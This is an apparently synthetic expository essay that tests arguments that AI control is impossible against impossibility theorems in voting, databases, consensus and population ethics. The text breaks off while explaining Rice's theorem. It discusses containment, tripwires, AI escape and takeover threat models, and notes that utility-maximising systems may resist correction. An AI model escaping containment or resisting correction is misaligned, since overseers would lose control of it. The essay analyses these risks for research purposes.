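# If Safe Autonomous AI Were Impossible: Impossibility Theorems and the Choice Between Forgoing AI and Accepting Catastrophe

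## The argument and the terms it uses

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people can keep very capable AI from doing serious harm. Most researchers who work on it look for a solution, and so assume that one exists. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) objected that nobody had shown the problem to be solvable even in principle. He and a few other writers think it has no solution.

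This view leads to the following argument. A machine that acts on its own, can do almost any task and keeps learning will do things its makers did not foresee. Nobody can prove that all of those actions will be safe. Given enough time, one of them will be unsafe, and the damage may be irreparable. Society can avoid that only by not building such machines, which means giving up whatever good they would have done.

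Its defenders often model the argument on impossibility theorems. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object can satisfy a stated list of conditions all at once. Arrow's theorem on voting and the CAP theorem on distributed databases are the usual models, and *The CAP Theorem for AI Agents* carries the second over to AI. Set out in numbered lines, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

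1. Nobody can guarantee the containment of autonomous general AI.
2. A system without such a guarantee will sooner or later escape containment.
3. Such an escape is catastrophic.
4. The only alternative is to forgo such systems.
5. So society must pick the less bad of two failures.

A guarantee here means a proof that a property holds in every case covered, rather than evidence that it usually holds. A catastrophe is irreversible harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. Forgoing a class of systems means deciding not to build or run them, either temporarily or permanently.

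The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. It also requires an unstated fifth, that forgoing these systems would be a large loss. If society lost nothing by forgoing them, it would not build them and would face no dilemma. Writers in this field seldom defend the fifth premise at length. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, for instance, begins from the familiar promise that a single superintelligent mind could create utopian worlds.

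Premises 1 and 2 are easy to confuse. Remmelt Ellen (2023) distinguishes them in *The Control Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He credits the reasoning to his mentor, Forrest Landry. By "uncontainability" he means that nobody can establish a valid upper limit on the chance that such AI eventually kills everyone. By "convergence" he means that this chance climbs towards certainty. Uncontainability concerns what people can know, while convergence concerns what will happen. The first can be true without the second, just as a bridge that no engineer has inspected may still stand for centuries. Ellen believes both claims, but he thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build such AI. He appeals to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a possibly ruinous technology until they have good grounds to think it safe. Anyone who accepts this argument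 can drop premise 2, the prediction of eventual catastrophe, and treat the choice as a decision under uncertainty.

Premise 1 also comes in a weaker and a stronger version. Yampolskiy concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe. Ellen makes the stronger claim that even a ceiling on the risk, say one in a million, cannot be proven. If only the weaker version is true, engineers might still prove a ceiling so low that premise 2 would not matter over any period people care about. Yampolskiy would not accept such a ceiling as enough, since he holds that only complete safety is enough when humanity's existence is at stake, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from any theorem.

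### Autonomy, generality, continued learning and containment

Autonomy means acting without step-by-step human direction. A robot lawnmower that cuts the grass on schedule while its owner is at work has a little autonomy. Generality means working across many domains, like a caretaker who unblocks drains and also handles the building's insurance. Continued learning means that a system changes through use. An email filter does this in a modest way when it starts hiding a sender's messages after its user has twice marked them as junk.

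Containment means keeping a system's effects on the world within limits people have set, by any method. If a family wants to keep its dog out of the road, a fence, a lead and training all count as containment.

Real systems combine these properties in different ways. A chess engine is autonomous within the game, since it picks every move unaided, but it has only one domain and normally does not change after release. A chatbot can discuss law, cookery and computer code, but it mostly waits for a person's next message, and its parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) usually stay the same between releases. A self-directed research agent takes a goal, such as finding a cheaper battery material, then chooses the experiments, writes and runs the code, and decides what to try next. It is far more autonomous than the chatbot and may be as general. Whether it keeps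 learning depends on how its developers built it. Keeping notes leaves the underlying model unchanged, but an agent that retrains itself on its own results has all three properties and is autonomous general AI in the sense of premise 1.

What the argument can show depends a good deal on the system it considers. Yampolskiy grants that people can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it fully. His subject is the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, which he picks because anyone who solved it could also handle the easier cases. That choice makes sense for someone seeking a solution, but a proof that the hardest case has none would leave the easier cases open. Yampolskiy connects them by forecasting that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case.

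Ellen defines general AI differently, as "self-sufficient learning machinery" that needs no further help from people to run, maintain and produce its own parts. A corporation that had automated its whole chain of production would qualify. He placed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he wrote, in a gap between narrow and general AI. By his definition, a research agent that depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips is not general AI, however clever it is. Anyone who applies Ellen's conclusion to such an agent must also assume that building it leads to self-sufficient AI.

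### Containment from outside, and alignment

The fence and the dog's training correspond to two families of safety methods, which Yampolskiy, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls capability control and motivational control. Capability control limits what a system can do. Developers run it in a restricted environment, fit an off switch, or set tripwires that detect forbidden behaviour. Motivational control tries to produce a system that would do no harm even without those restraints. The usual word for this aim is alignment, and an aligned system shares its makers' goals.

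The argument works only if containment and alignment are both unreliable. If containment fails but the system is aligned, its effects still stay within the limits people would have set, so premise 3 is false of it. If the system is hostile but containment holds, premise 2 is false.

Few people in this debate defend containment as a lasting solution. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence. A critic of Ellen, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Control Problem*, conceded that containing an AI as it grows more intelligent is likely to be "a fraught exercise", and said he was approaching the problem from alignment instead. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that alignment is unreliable too.

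Ellen tries to derive that claim from the limits of control. He reasons that an aligned system still has to keep its effects in line with its values, and that it can do so only by repeating five steps. It detects what is happening, models its surroundings, simulates what its actions would cause, compares the result with its values, and corrects course. A well-meaning AI that runs a chemical plant, for example, has to sense what leaves the pipes, model where the water goes, predict what the discharge will do to people downstream, compare that with the harm it is willing to cause, and adjust the valves. If its sensors miss a chemical, it may harm those people despite its good intentions. Ellen concludes that, because each step loses something and the losses compound, any general limit on control is also a limit on alignment.

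The step from control to alignment is useful because it answers the objection that a friendly machine needs no controlling, but it proves less than Ellen wants. He accepts that every method of control is incomplete and that the question is whether people can have at least as much control as they need. His post estimates neither quantity. Operators of ordinary chemical plants also have incomplete control, and it is usually enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar argument, that a capable AI would be good enough at forming accurate beliefs to correct its own errors. Ellen asked how anyone could know that the correction would suffice for a guarantee. That is a fair question, and nobody in the exchange could answer it, but it supports only premise 1. To establish premise 2, he would have to show that the correction falls short.

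The word "uncontainable" adds to the confusion. As Ellen notes, Yampolskiy has used it to mean that nobody can confine an AI's actions to a box, whereas Ellen means that no method, including alignment, can bound the risk. Evidence that an AI can act outside its box therefore supports Yampolskiy's claim but has almost no bearing on Ellen's.

### Two senses of "impossible"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, noticed that people in his field used "impossible" in two senses. It could mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms, or it could mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on making advanced AI safe, admitted that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. He had once ignored the problem of making a superintelligence friendly because he thought it was obviously impossible, but some years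 later he was working on it as a problem that was merely extremely difficult. He explained that a person who does not understand a domain will search for a way to solve the problem and find none, whether or not one exists.

Flying machines and perpetual motion machines show the difference between looking impossible and being provably impossible. Building a heavier-than-air flying machine once looked hopeless, but one working example was enough to show that it was possible, because "impossible" is a claim about every design that anyone will ever think of. Yudkowsky points out that people understand gears, and can therefore prove that no collection of gears obeying known physics will make a perpetual motion machine, without testing each collection. Ellen uses the same two examples and allows, before making his case, that long-term safe AI could turn out to resemble either.

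Even the proof about gears holds only where known physics holds. A strict impossibility claim therefore consists of axioms and a derivation, and a critic may attack either. If the axioms aren't stated, the critic has nothing definite to attack, and the claim becomes closer to "I see no way to do it".

Most published claims about AI fall between the two. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction and says he is aiming for the strict sense, but he promises arguments, with mathematical proofs "where possible". *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* sets aside the empirical question of how one might control an AI and makes the strict claim in its title. Ellen describes how to derive a strict result: define "control", "general AI" and "stays safe", state the laws that any such physical system must obey, and derive a contradiction. But he leaves out the formal reasoning to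 keep the post short.

One persistent commenter on *The Control Problem* argued to Ellen that it is easy to describe toy worlds in which a mind does manage all of its own side effects, so the difficulty must come from particular facts about the actual world. Safe AI would then be unsolvable in practice at most, and not in logic. Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development. That may be true, but an argument from practical difficulty is not as conclusive as a theorem, and it has to be weighed against other practical estimates of what engineers may achieve.

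The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what, and neither has yet produced the proof it asks of the other. Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend money on it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He also quotes Yudkowsky's opposing point that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible mind, including human minds. Ellen, posting as Remmelt (2025), discussed the evidence for solvability in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*. The analogies he had met were that humans can align with humans, that language models already do much of what people ask, and that engineers have solved other problems that seemed impossible. None of these is a proof. The human analogy is the most interesting, but a reader of his earlier post had already questioned it by asking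 which less intelligent thing humanity has stayed aligned to.

### Why people look for a theorem

An impossibility proof is hard to find, but Johnston (2022), in *Are there any impossibility theorems for strong and safe AI*, gave people who want safe AI a practical reason to look for one. Suppose a theorem showed that, under certain assumptions, no AI can be both strong and safe. Every proposal for safe AI would then have to violate at least one of those assumptions, and a reviewer could begin by asking which one. An author who could not answer would probably have overlooked something.

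Johnston sketched how such a theorem might go. People want an AI tool that is easy to instruct and can do a wide variety of complex things. To produce complex results from simple instructions, the AI needs a lot of latitude in how it acts. The only few ways to achieve complex goals reliably look something like expected utility maximisation, which means weighing the possible outcomes of each action by their probability and value, then taking the action with the highest total. Agents with very different goals also tend to pursue the same means, such as more computing power, which is called instrumental convergence. Given this tendency, the AI is likely to exploit its latitude in dangerous ways.

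Even a rough sketch helps identify which assumption a design rejects. A designer who makes users spell out each stage of a task gives up easy instruction. Another might look for a way to do complex work that does not resemble maximisation, which would deny that there are only a few ways to do it. The five-line argument can be used in the same way. Developers who require a person to approve each action have reduced autonomy, and developers who freeze the parameters have stopped the learning. Their systems may be worth having, but they fall outside the class that premise 1 describes. Other kinds of AI would therefore remain if autonomous general AI were forgone, and how bad the loss would be depends on how much of the benefit they can deliver.

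One reply directed Johnston to Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that recommends such theorems to researchers in AI safety and policy as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings". Another offered a similar informal argument, that a system which maximises utility will tend to resist correction. Johnston's sketch is not yet a theorem. Its last step is that the AI is "likely" to exploit its latitude, which does not establish a contradiction. A proof would need to replace "likely" with "always" or a proven minimum probability, and to define "dangerous" precisely.

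## How impossibility theorems force a choice in other fields

Researchers in economics, computer science and philosophy have derived the kind of contradiction that Johnston's sketch lacks. Their responses matter as much to the argument about AI as the proofs do. Each theorem meant they had to give something up, but they often found that giving up very little was enough, and most of them continued their work.

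### Arrow's theorem on voting

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group can turn its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking for the group. Earlier writers had taken particular voting methods and studied their merits. Arrow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), started from properties that people might expect of any method and asked which methods have them. He proved that if there are at least three options, no method meets all five of these conditions:

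- Unrestricted preferences: the method gives a result whatever rankings the members hand in.
- A transitive social ranking: the result orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- Pareto: if every member ranks A above B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks A against B depends only on how its members rank A against B, and not on where they put C.
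- No dictator: there is no member whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

A method can easily meet four of the five conditions. One that always copies a particular member's ranking fails only the ban on dictators, and one that always returns the same ranking, whatever the members want, fails only the Pareto condition.

A much older puzzle shows the kind of trouble that Arrow generalised. Suppose three councillors have to choose between a library, a pool and a park, and rank them as follows:

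| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Pool | Park |
| Bob | Pool | Park | Library |
| Cat | Park | Library | Pool |

They vote on two projects at a time. The library beats the pool because Ann and Cat prefer it, and the pool beats the park because Ann and Bob prefer it. A transitive ranking would have to put the library above the park, but Bob and Cat prefer the park. Whichever project the council picks, a majority would prefer another.

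The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. It illustrates Arrow's theorem but does not prove it, because it shows only that one method, majority voting on pairs, breaks one condition for one set of rankings. Another method could still have satisfied all the conditions. Arrow's proof rules that out because it covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet.

One way out is to drop the demand that the method handle every possible set of rankings. Suppose the councillors are setting the office thermostat to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. Each has a favourite temperature and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting on pairs always produces a proper ranking, with the median voter's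 favourite at the top. If Bob wants 18 degrees, Cat 20 and Ann 22, then Bob and Cat vote for 20 over 22, and Ann and Cat vote for 20 over 18, so 20 wins.

Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle are not single-peaked. If they were, the three options could be placed along a line so that the middle one was nobody's last choice, but the library, the pool and the park are each somebody's last choice. Black's result therefore helps only a council that has reason to expect single-peaked preferences. Some evidence suggests that discussion can move a group towards such preferences, though it does not always do so.

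The other way out is to give the method more information. A ranking records the order of a person's preferences but leaves out their strength. Arrow left strength out on purpose, because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Suppose the councillors could measure satisfaction on a common scale from 0 to 10:

| Councillor | Library | Pool | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 5 | 4 |
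| Bob | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Cat | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 19 | 13 |

Their rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone and the pool wins easily. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of preferences avoids the impossibility only if the numbers are comparable between people. If Bob's 10 might mean less than Ann's 5, the totals are meaningless and the impossibility returns.

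### The CAP theorem on distributed databases

A distributed database keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which exchange messages to keep the copies synchronized. In 2000, Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no such system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Two years later, Gilbert and Lynch defined the three properties precisely and proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

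Consistency means that the service behaves as if it had one copy of the data and handled requests one at a time, so once a change to an entry is complete, no later lookup returns the old value. Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that the service's other guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between servers. A partition is a failure that splits the servers into groups that cannot communicate with each other.

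Suppose a theatre sells tickets through one server in London and another in Sydney, and both list seat 12 as free. The proof then goes like this:

1. Assume that some program gives the two servers all three properties.
2. The network fails and loses every message between London and Sydney.
3. A customer buys seat 12 through the London server. Because the service is available, London has to complete the sale, even though it cannot reach Sydney.
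4. Later, a customer in Sydney asks whether seat 12 is free. Because the service is available, the Sydney server has to answer.
5. Sydney has received nothing from London, so its data are exactly what they would be if nobody had bought the seat. In that case the only consistent answer would be "free". The same program with the same data gives the same answer, so Sydney answers "free" now.
6. The sale finished before the question arrived, so the only consistent answer is "sold". This contradicts step 5, and the program assumed in step 1 cannot exist.

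No program, however clever, can make up for the information Sydney lacks. Gilbert and Lynch first proved the result for servers without clocks, then showed that it still holds when they have clocks.

Brewer's idea first appeared as the slogan "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick any two", which suggests three kinds of database, each lacking one property. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) records that later debate found this misleading, because nobody could say clearly how a system that gives up partition tolerance differs from one that gives up availability. Designers can hardly choose to give up partition tolerance, because they can't prevent every cable failure.

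Brewer himself called "two of three" misleading in 2012. Partitions are rare, he wrote, and a service has little reason to give up consistency or availability except during one. Even then, it can choose differently for different operations, users or pieces of data. All three properties also come in degrees.

Brewer's example was a cash machine that cannot check a customer's balance because it has lost contact with the bank. It could refuse every withdrawal, which would sacrifice availability, or pay out any sum and risk a huge overdraft. Real machines instead keep paying up to a limit, perhaps $200, and the bank charges a fee and expects repayment if an account is overdrawn. The bank gives up a little of each property and limits its losses. This works because the bank can correct the mistake afterwards. A catastrophe is irreversible, so Brewer's approach could help with AI only if the limit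 were low enough to prevent one.

### Agreement among computers that may crash

A third theorem concerns consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree. Suppose a bank's computers must decide whether to record a transfer or cancel it. They must never reach different decisions. Both outcomes must be possible, since otherwise a rule that always cancels would count as a solution. The computers must also always reach a decision eventually.

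In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can meet these demands if even one computer might stop without warning. They assumed that the network eventually delivers every message correctly, but that a message can take any length of time and the computers have no clocks to measure the delay. The other computers therefore cannot tell whether a silent computer has crashed or is only slow.

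The proof constructs a run of the protocol that never ends. Call a state of the system "open" if both decisions are still possible.

1. At least one starting state is open. Suppose instead that the computers' initial votes always fixed the outcome. Take a set of votes that leads to "record" and change the votes one by one until they lead to "cancel". At some point, changing a single computer's vote must flip the outcome. But that computer might crash before it sends anything. The others would then behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, so its vote could not have fixed the outcome.
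2. From any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system in an open state. If it could not, there would be a moment at which the outcome hung on the order in which one computer handled two steps. If that computer went quiet at that moment, the others would have to decide without knowing the order, and in one of the two cases their decision would contradict the outcome already fixed. (Steps taken by two different computers lead to the same state in either order, so the outcome cannot hang on those.)
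3. Let the computers take turns, and use step 2 each time to deliver the oldest waiting message. Every message arrives, every computer keeps working, and the system stays open for ever.

No computer crashes in this endless run. The protocol fails because its rules also have to work in case one does.

Fischer and colleagues added that their theorem did not show that consensus is unsolvable in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the protocol finish with probability 1. Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* had already taken the second approach in 1983, after an early announcement of the theorem. His protocol makes random choices and reaches a decision with probability 1 as long as a majority of the computers keep running. This holds even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the order of events.

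"With probability 1" is weaker than "always". If someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, the chance of still tossing after 10 throws is 1 in 1,024, and after 20 throws it is about one in a million. The chance shrinks towards zero, so the game ends with probability 1, but an endless row of tails is still a possible sequence. Ben-Or's protocol likewise finishes with probability 1 but not in every possible run, so it does not contradict the theorem, which rules out only protocols that finish in every possible run. Nor does "probability 1" by itself limit how long a decision will take. For a bank, though, the difference between Ben-Or's guarantee and the impossible one hardly matters in practice, because the chance that the protocol never finishes is zero.

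Brooker (2014), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, observed that impossibility proofs lead researchers to look for the smallest change to the model that gets round them, and he named Ben-Or's result as his favourite example. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey of two decades of this work, lists other changes: assumptions about timing, devices that detect failures, and stronger ways of synchronising the computers.

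### Arrhenius's theorem in population ethics

Population ethics studies how to compare possible futures that contain different numbers of people. It is surprisingly hard to find a theory that meets all the conditions that seem indisputable. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* gives as examples the conditions that a future in which everyone is better off is better, and that it is better to create happy people than unhappy ones.

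Suppose numbers measure how good a life is, with lives below zero not worth living. One theory ranks populations by total welfare. A hundred people at level 10 have a total of 1,000, while 11,000 people at level 0.1 have 1,100, so the theory implies that the larger population is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking populations by average welfare avoids this conclusion. But suppose the hundred people at level 10 could add either a hundred people at level 1 or one person at level −1. The first addition would lower the average to 5.5 and the second only to about 9.9, so ranking by average implies that it is better to create one person whose life is not worth living than a hundred people whose lives are.

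In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the problem is general. Any complete ranking of populations has to accept at least one unwelcome conclusion. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restated the options informally as a list of six:

- The Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.
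- The Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. (Eckersley's own wording is stronger and involves a few people who suffer torture.)
- The Very Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: for any population of equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with less equality and less happiness, both in total and on average.
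- Anti-Dominance: one population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
- Anti-Addition: it can be bad to add a group of people, yet better to add a larger group who are worse off.
- Extreme Priority: no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's slide from just above zero to just below it.

As in Condorcet's puzzle, the proof builds a cycle. The principles that rule out the six conclusions require each population in a series to be better than the one before, but they also require the last to be worse than the first.

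*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a simpler proof that plausible assumptions lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Welfare is measured in whole numbers, with 10 for a splendid life and 3 for one barely worth living. The first assumption is that for any number of people at one level, some number of people one level down would be at least as good. The second is that if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better. By the first assumption, some population at level 9 is at least as good as 1,000 people at level 10, some population at level 8 is at least as good as that one, and so on down to level 2. By the second, raising everyone in the level 2 population to level 3 makes it better. A population at level 3 is therefore better than 1,000 people with splendid lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.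 To reject it, a philosopher must reject one of the two assumptions, the transitivity of "better", or the idea that a finite number of small steps leads from splendid lives to poor ones.

A philosopher can also accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and some do. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, noted that this avoids all the earlier results, because they depended on a condition that rules the conclusion out. He then proved a theorem from weaker conditions, which accepting the conclusion does not avoid.

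### Uncertain objectives for AI systems

Eckersley, who worked on AI policy, thought these results posed a practical problem because many AI systems pursue a mathematical objective that in effect ranks every outcome. If such a system allocates doctors' time or chooses military targets, its objective must imply one of the unwelcome conclusions. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help, because Arrhenius's theorem applies to any complete ranking, however the system obtained it. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare does not help either, since a rate that looks sensible for today's population could become absurd for a much larger one. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible for engineers to pick a conclusion to accept while people disagree so widely about which one is tolerable.

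Eckersley proposed that systems in high-stakes settings should have uncertain objectives instead. In one version, a system may treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proved that leaving a single comparison open is never enough. Suppose ethical principles require Y to be better than X, Z better than Y, and X better than Z. If only the comparison between X and Z is left open, the other two still imply that Z is better than X, so at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay open.

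In the other version, the system assigns probabilities, such as a 70% chance that Y is better than X. Eckersley proved that in a cycle of *n* steps, at least one principle must have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. Any definite ranking violates at least one of the principles, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1, and *n* numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot all be smaller than 1/*n*. In a three-step cycle, for example, some principle has at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

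The proposal changes how a system handles the conflict without removing it. A system that is unsure what to do can ask a person, look for a clearly better option, choose at random or do nothing, and Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. He also accepts that any rule for acting on uncertain objectives will sometimes violate a principle, if only by inaction, but he claims that the violations will not systematically favour the same objective. He conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would leave other agents their power unless those agents posed a broad threat, whereas agents with certain and open-ended objectives would almost always try to disempower everyone else. He offers no proof of this, but if he is right, uncertain objectives would be a reason to doubt that an escape from containment must be catastrophic.

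### Five responses to an impossibility theorem

People who face one of these theorems can drop or weaken a condition, restrict the range of cases, accept a small probability of failure, or abandon the project.

Dropping a condition is the most direct response, and what is lost depends on the condition. A council that gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives can use the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. With four options, a first place earns four points and a last place earns one. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Option B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. The method therefore rewards dishonest voting, an objection to which Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom it is named,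 reportedly replied that he intended it for honest people.

Some of the most useful conditions to drop are assumptions in a theorem's set-up that are not listed among its conditions. Arrow's theorem assumes that voters submit only rankings, though this is not one of his five conditions, and comparable utilities help because they remove that restriction. Similarly, clocks help with consensus if the computers also know the longest time that a message and its reply can take, because a longer silence then means that a computer has crashed.

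Weakening a condition may gain almost nothing or nearly everything. Arrow's theorem requires a group's preferences to be transitive, for ties as well as strict preferences. If the requirement is relaxed for ties, some methods meet the other conditions, but Allan Gibbard proved that they all give power to an oligarchy, which few councils would consider an improvement on a dictator. The group prefers A to B whenever every oligarch does, and any oligarch who prefers B can block that preference.

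The theatre's servers do much better. Gilbert and Lynch showed that if the servers have clocks and the network either delivers a message within a known time or loses it, the Sydney server can wait long enough for a reply from London before it answers from its own records. The service then always responds. It gives out-of-date answers only when the network has lost messages, and it stops doing so within a fixed time once the connection is back. Without clocks, even this weaker guarantee is impossible, because a lost message looks the same as a late one.

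Assuming single-peaked preferences is one way to restrict the range of cases. Fischer and colleagues gave another example in the same paper as their theorem. If computers can crash only before the protocol starts, and a majority are running at that point, there is a protocol by which all the running computers always reach the same decision. Something similar may be true in population ethics. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers whether all the rival theories might recommend the same policy, given the facts about the climate. If they did, Arrhenius's theorem would still hold, but it would not affect the choice of policy. How far such a restriction can be relied on depends on the evidence that the excluded cases will not come up.

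The lowest achievable probability of failure also varies between theorems. Ben-Or reduced it to zero. The CAP theorem allows less improvement. Brewer had originally required only that almost all requests receive a response, but Gilbert and Lynch remarked that this makes no difference when the network can fail in any way at all, since a coin toss in Sydney reveals nothing about a sale in London. Eckersley's bound of 1/*n* lies between these two. A proof that certainty is impossible therefore does not settle the size of the remaining risk, which has to be worked out for each theorem. For AI too, the lack of a guarantee does not show that the risk is large, or that engineers could make it small.

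The political scientist William Riker came closest to abandoning the project. He took Arrow's theorem to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Others replied that it is unreasonable to require a voting method to meet all of Arrow's conditions, so failing to meet them all is no great loss. Riker's conclusion follows only if every other response to the theorem is unacceptable, which Arrow did not prove and which depends on judgements about values and politics.

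Forgoing autonomous general AI is also a way of abandoning a project. Under premise 4 it is the only alternative, which is true only if dropping a condition, weakening one, restricting the cases and accepting a small risk would all fail. Defenders of the premise may be right, but they have to show that each of these four options fails, and a theorem about containment would not show that.

### When a theorem forces a choice

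A theorem can force a choice only if its conditions are exact, and an exact condition can differ from the everyday meaning of the word used for it. The word "available" in the CAP theorem is an example. Brooker's *Let's Consign CAP to the Cabinet of Curiosities* describes a database with seven clients during a network partition. Six can reach most of the servers and can still read and write consistent data. The seventh can reach only a server that has been cut off. The whole system is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition, because one working server cannot properly answer a request. Most engineers would call it available, since it still works for six of the seven clients. In practice, operators usually redirect the seventh client to a working group of servers, and nobody notices a problem. Brooker accepts the theorem but thinks it almost irrelevant to people who build cloud services,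 though it matters more for phones and sensors that often lose their connection.

Even careful writers misstate the conditions of impossibility theorems. Eckersley suggested that Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI systems, partly on the grounds that it depends on a need for incentive compatibility, meaning that voters should have no reason to misreport their preferences. That is not one of Arrow's conditions, and he did not rely on strategic voting when he presented the theorem. The theorem would still apply to an AI system whose users were all honest if the system had only their rankings to work with. "Control" and "safe" are at least as ambiguous as "available", and a theorem about AI would have to define them before anyone could tell which systems it covers.

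A proof must also show that the conditions conflict in every case covered. A list of failures, however long, is not enough. Condorcet's cycle ruled out one voting method, and a hundred such examples would have ruled out only a hundred methods. Likewise, a list of AI systems that escaped their restrictions may be excellent evidence about similar systems, but it leaves open whether the restrictions would hold under a different design.

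Finally, the options must cover every possibility, which "pick any two" did not. If a proof shows that a system cannot fully have properties A, B and C all at once, then at least one of them must fall short, but the shortfall can be anything from tiny to total. The cash machine with its $200 limit is neither perfectly consistent nor perfectly available, and it works well. A writer who presents a choice between losing A altogether and losing B altogether needs a further argument that nothing in between is possible or worth having.

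The trilemmas proposed for AI and the five-line argument have to pass the same three tests. Even a proof of premise 1 from exact conditions would cover both a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping in a thousand years and one that escapes within a week.

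## Proofs that no procedure can certify every AI system as safe

The closest thing to a proof of premise 1 comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and cannot do. Its results on AI safety concern verifiers, which are procedures that take a description of a system and return a verdict on whether the system is safe. A verifier is sound if it never passes an unsafe system, and complete if it passes every safe one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since rejecting everything is sound and passing everything is complete. The theorems show that no algorithm can be both sound and complete for all programs and also reach a verdict every time.

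### The halting problem

A program that counts from 1 to 10 will finish, but one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 2 until it reaches an even number will run for ever. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and determines whether the program will ever stop on that input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such algorithm exists, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result.

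The proof uses the fact that a program's text is data, so any program can take its own text as input. For example, a spell-checker can check the file that contains its own code.

1. Assume that some algorithm, H, solves the halting problem. It always finishes and is always right.
2. Use H to write a new program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program would halt on its own text. If H returns "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If H returns "runs for ever", Contrary stops at once.
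3. Run Contrary on its own text.
4. If H returns "halts", Contrary loops for ever, so H is wrong. If H returns "runs for ever", Contrary stops, so H is wrong again.
5. H was supposed to be always right, so it cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Many cases may still be easy to answer, like the two counting programs above.

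Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If one could, running it alongside the program would solve the halting problem, because eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will. Most of the results below come from this asymmetry.

### Rice's theorem

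The halting problem matters for safety because Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on a program's outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose the property is "correctly converts Celsius to Fahrenheit". Given a working converter and any program M with an input x, we can build a hybrid that receives a temperature, runs M on x, discards the result and then converts the temperature. If M halts on x, the hybrid is a correct converter. If M runs for ever, the hybrid never outputs anything, so it is not a converter. An algorithm that could recognise every correct converter would therefore solve the halting problem.

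This argument does not depend on temperatures. Some properties, such as "never outputs an insult", do hold for a program that outputs nothing. For those properties, the hybrid should end with a program that lacks the property, and the rest of the argument is the same.

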